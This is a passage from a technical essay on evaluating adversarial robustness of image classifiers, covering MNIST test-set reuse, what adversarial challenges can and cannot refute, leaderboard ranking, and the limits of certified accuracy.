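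*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that a new MNIST test set also showed no overfitting, and attributes the general lack of overfitting partly to similarity between models. Testing two models that make nearly the same mistakes causes little more overfitting than testing one. Similarity between attacks, however, makes each additional failed attack weaker evidence of robustness.

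Robust accuracy has been tested less in this way. Its rankings probably carry over to new images too, since Croce and colleagues found a correlation between similar image collections, but the percentages may not. The eight-point drop in ordinary accuracy was about 25 times the standard error of the MNIST score, so when models are scored on new images, the choice of images can matter far more than the last few places on a leaderboard.

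### Four kinds of claim

A challenge can support some claims without any of the five premises. For example, a valid file of altered images sets an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on the original images, no matter who made the file or how few others tried.

The same file can refute a claim of higher accuracy, depending on how the claim is worded. Gupta's entry of May 2018 left the MNIST network with 88.85% accuracy, which rules out a robust accuracy of 89%. But Mądry and colleagues had claimed 89% only against the attacks in their own tests, and no new attack can refute that. A defender who wants a meaningful challenge has to state a figure that covers all allowed changes, and preferably a margin within which the claim still stands.

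An attack leaderboard ranks attacks directly, but only against one network and without accounting for the compute they use. Ranking models is harder because a model's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The order of two models is reliable only if the attacks miss about as many adversarial examples on one as on the other. That is a reasonable assumption for networks with similar designs and training, but it is doubtful when one of them has an unusual component, as several revised RobustBench records have shown.

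No number of failed attacks can guarantee robustness, because the posterior in the updating formula never reaches 1. Certified accuracy does provide a guarantee, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the images that someone has checked. For a new image, the user has to run the verifier again. The verifier may prove that no change within the bound alters the model's answer, but it cannot prove that the answer is right without the correct label.
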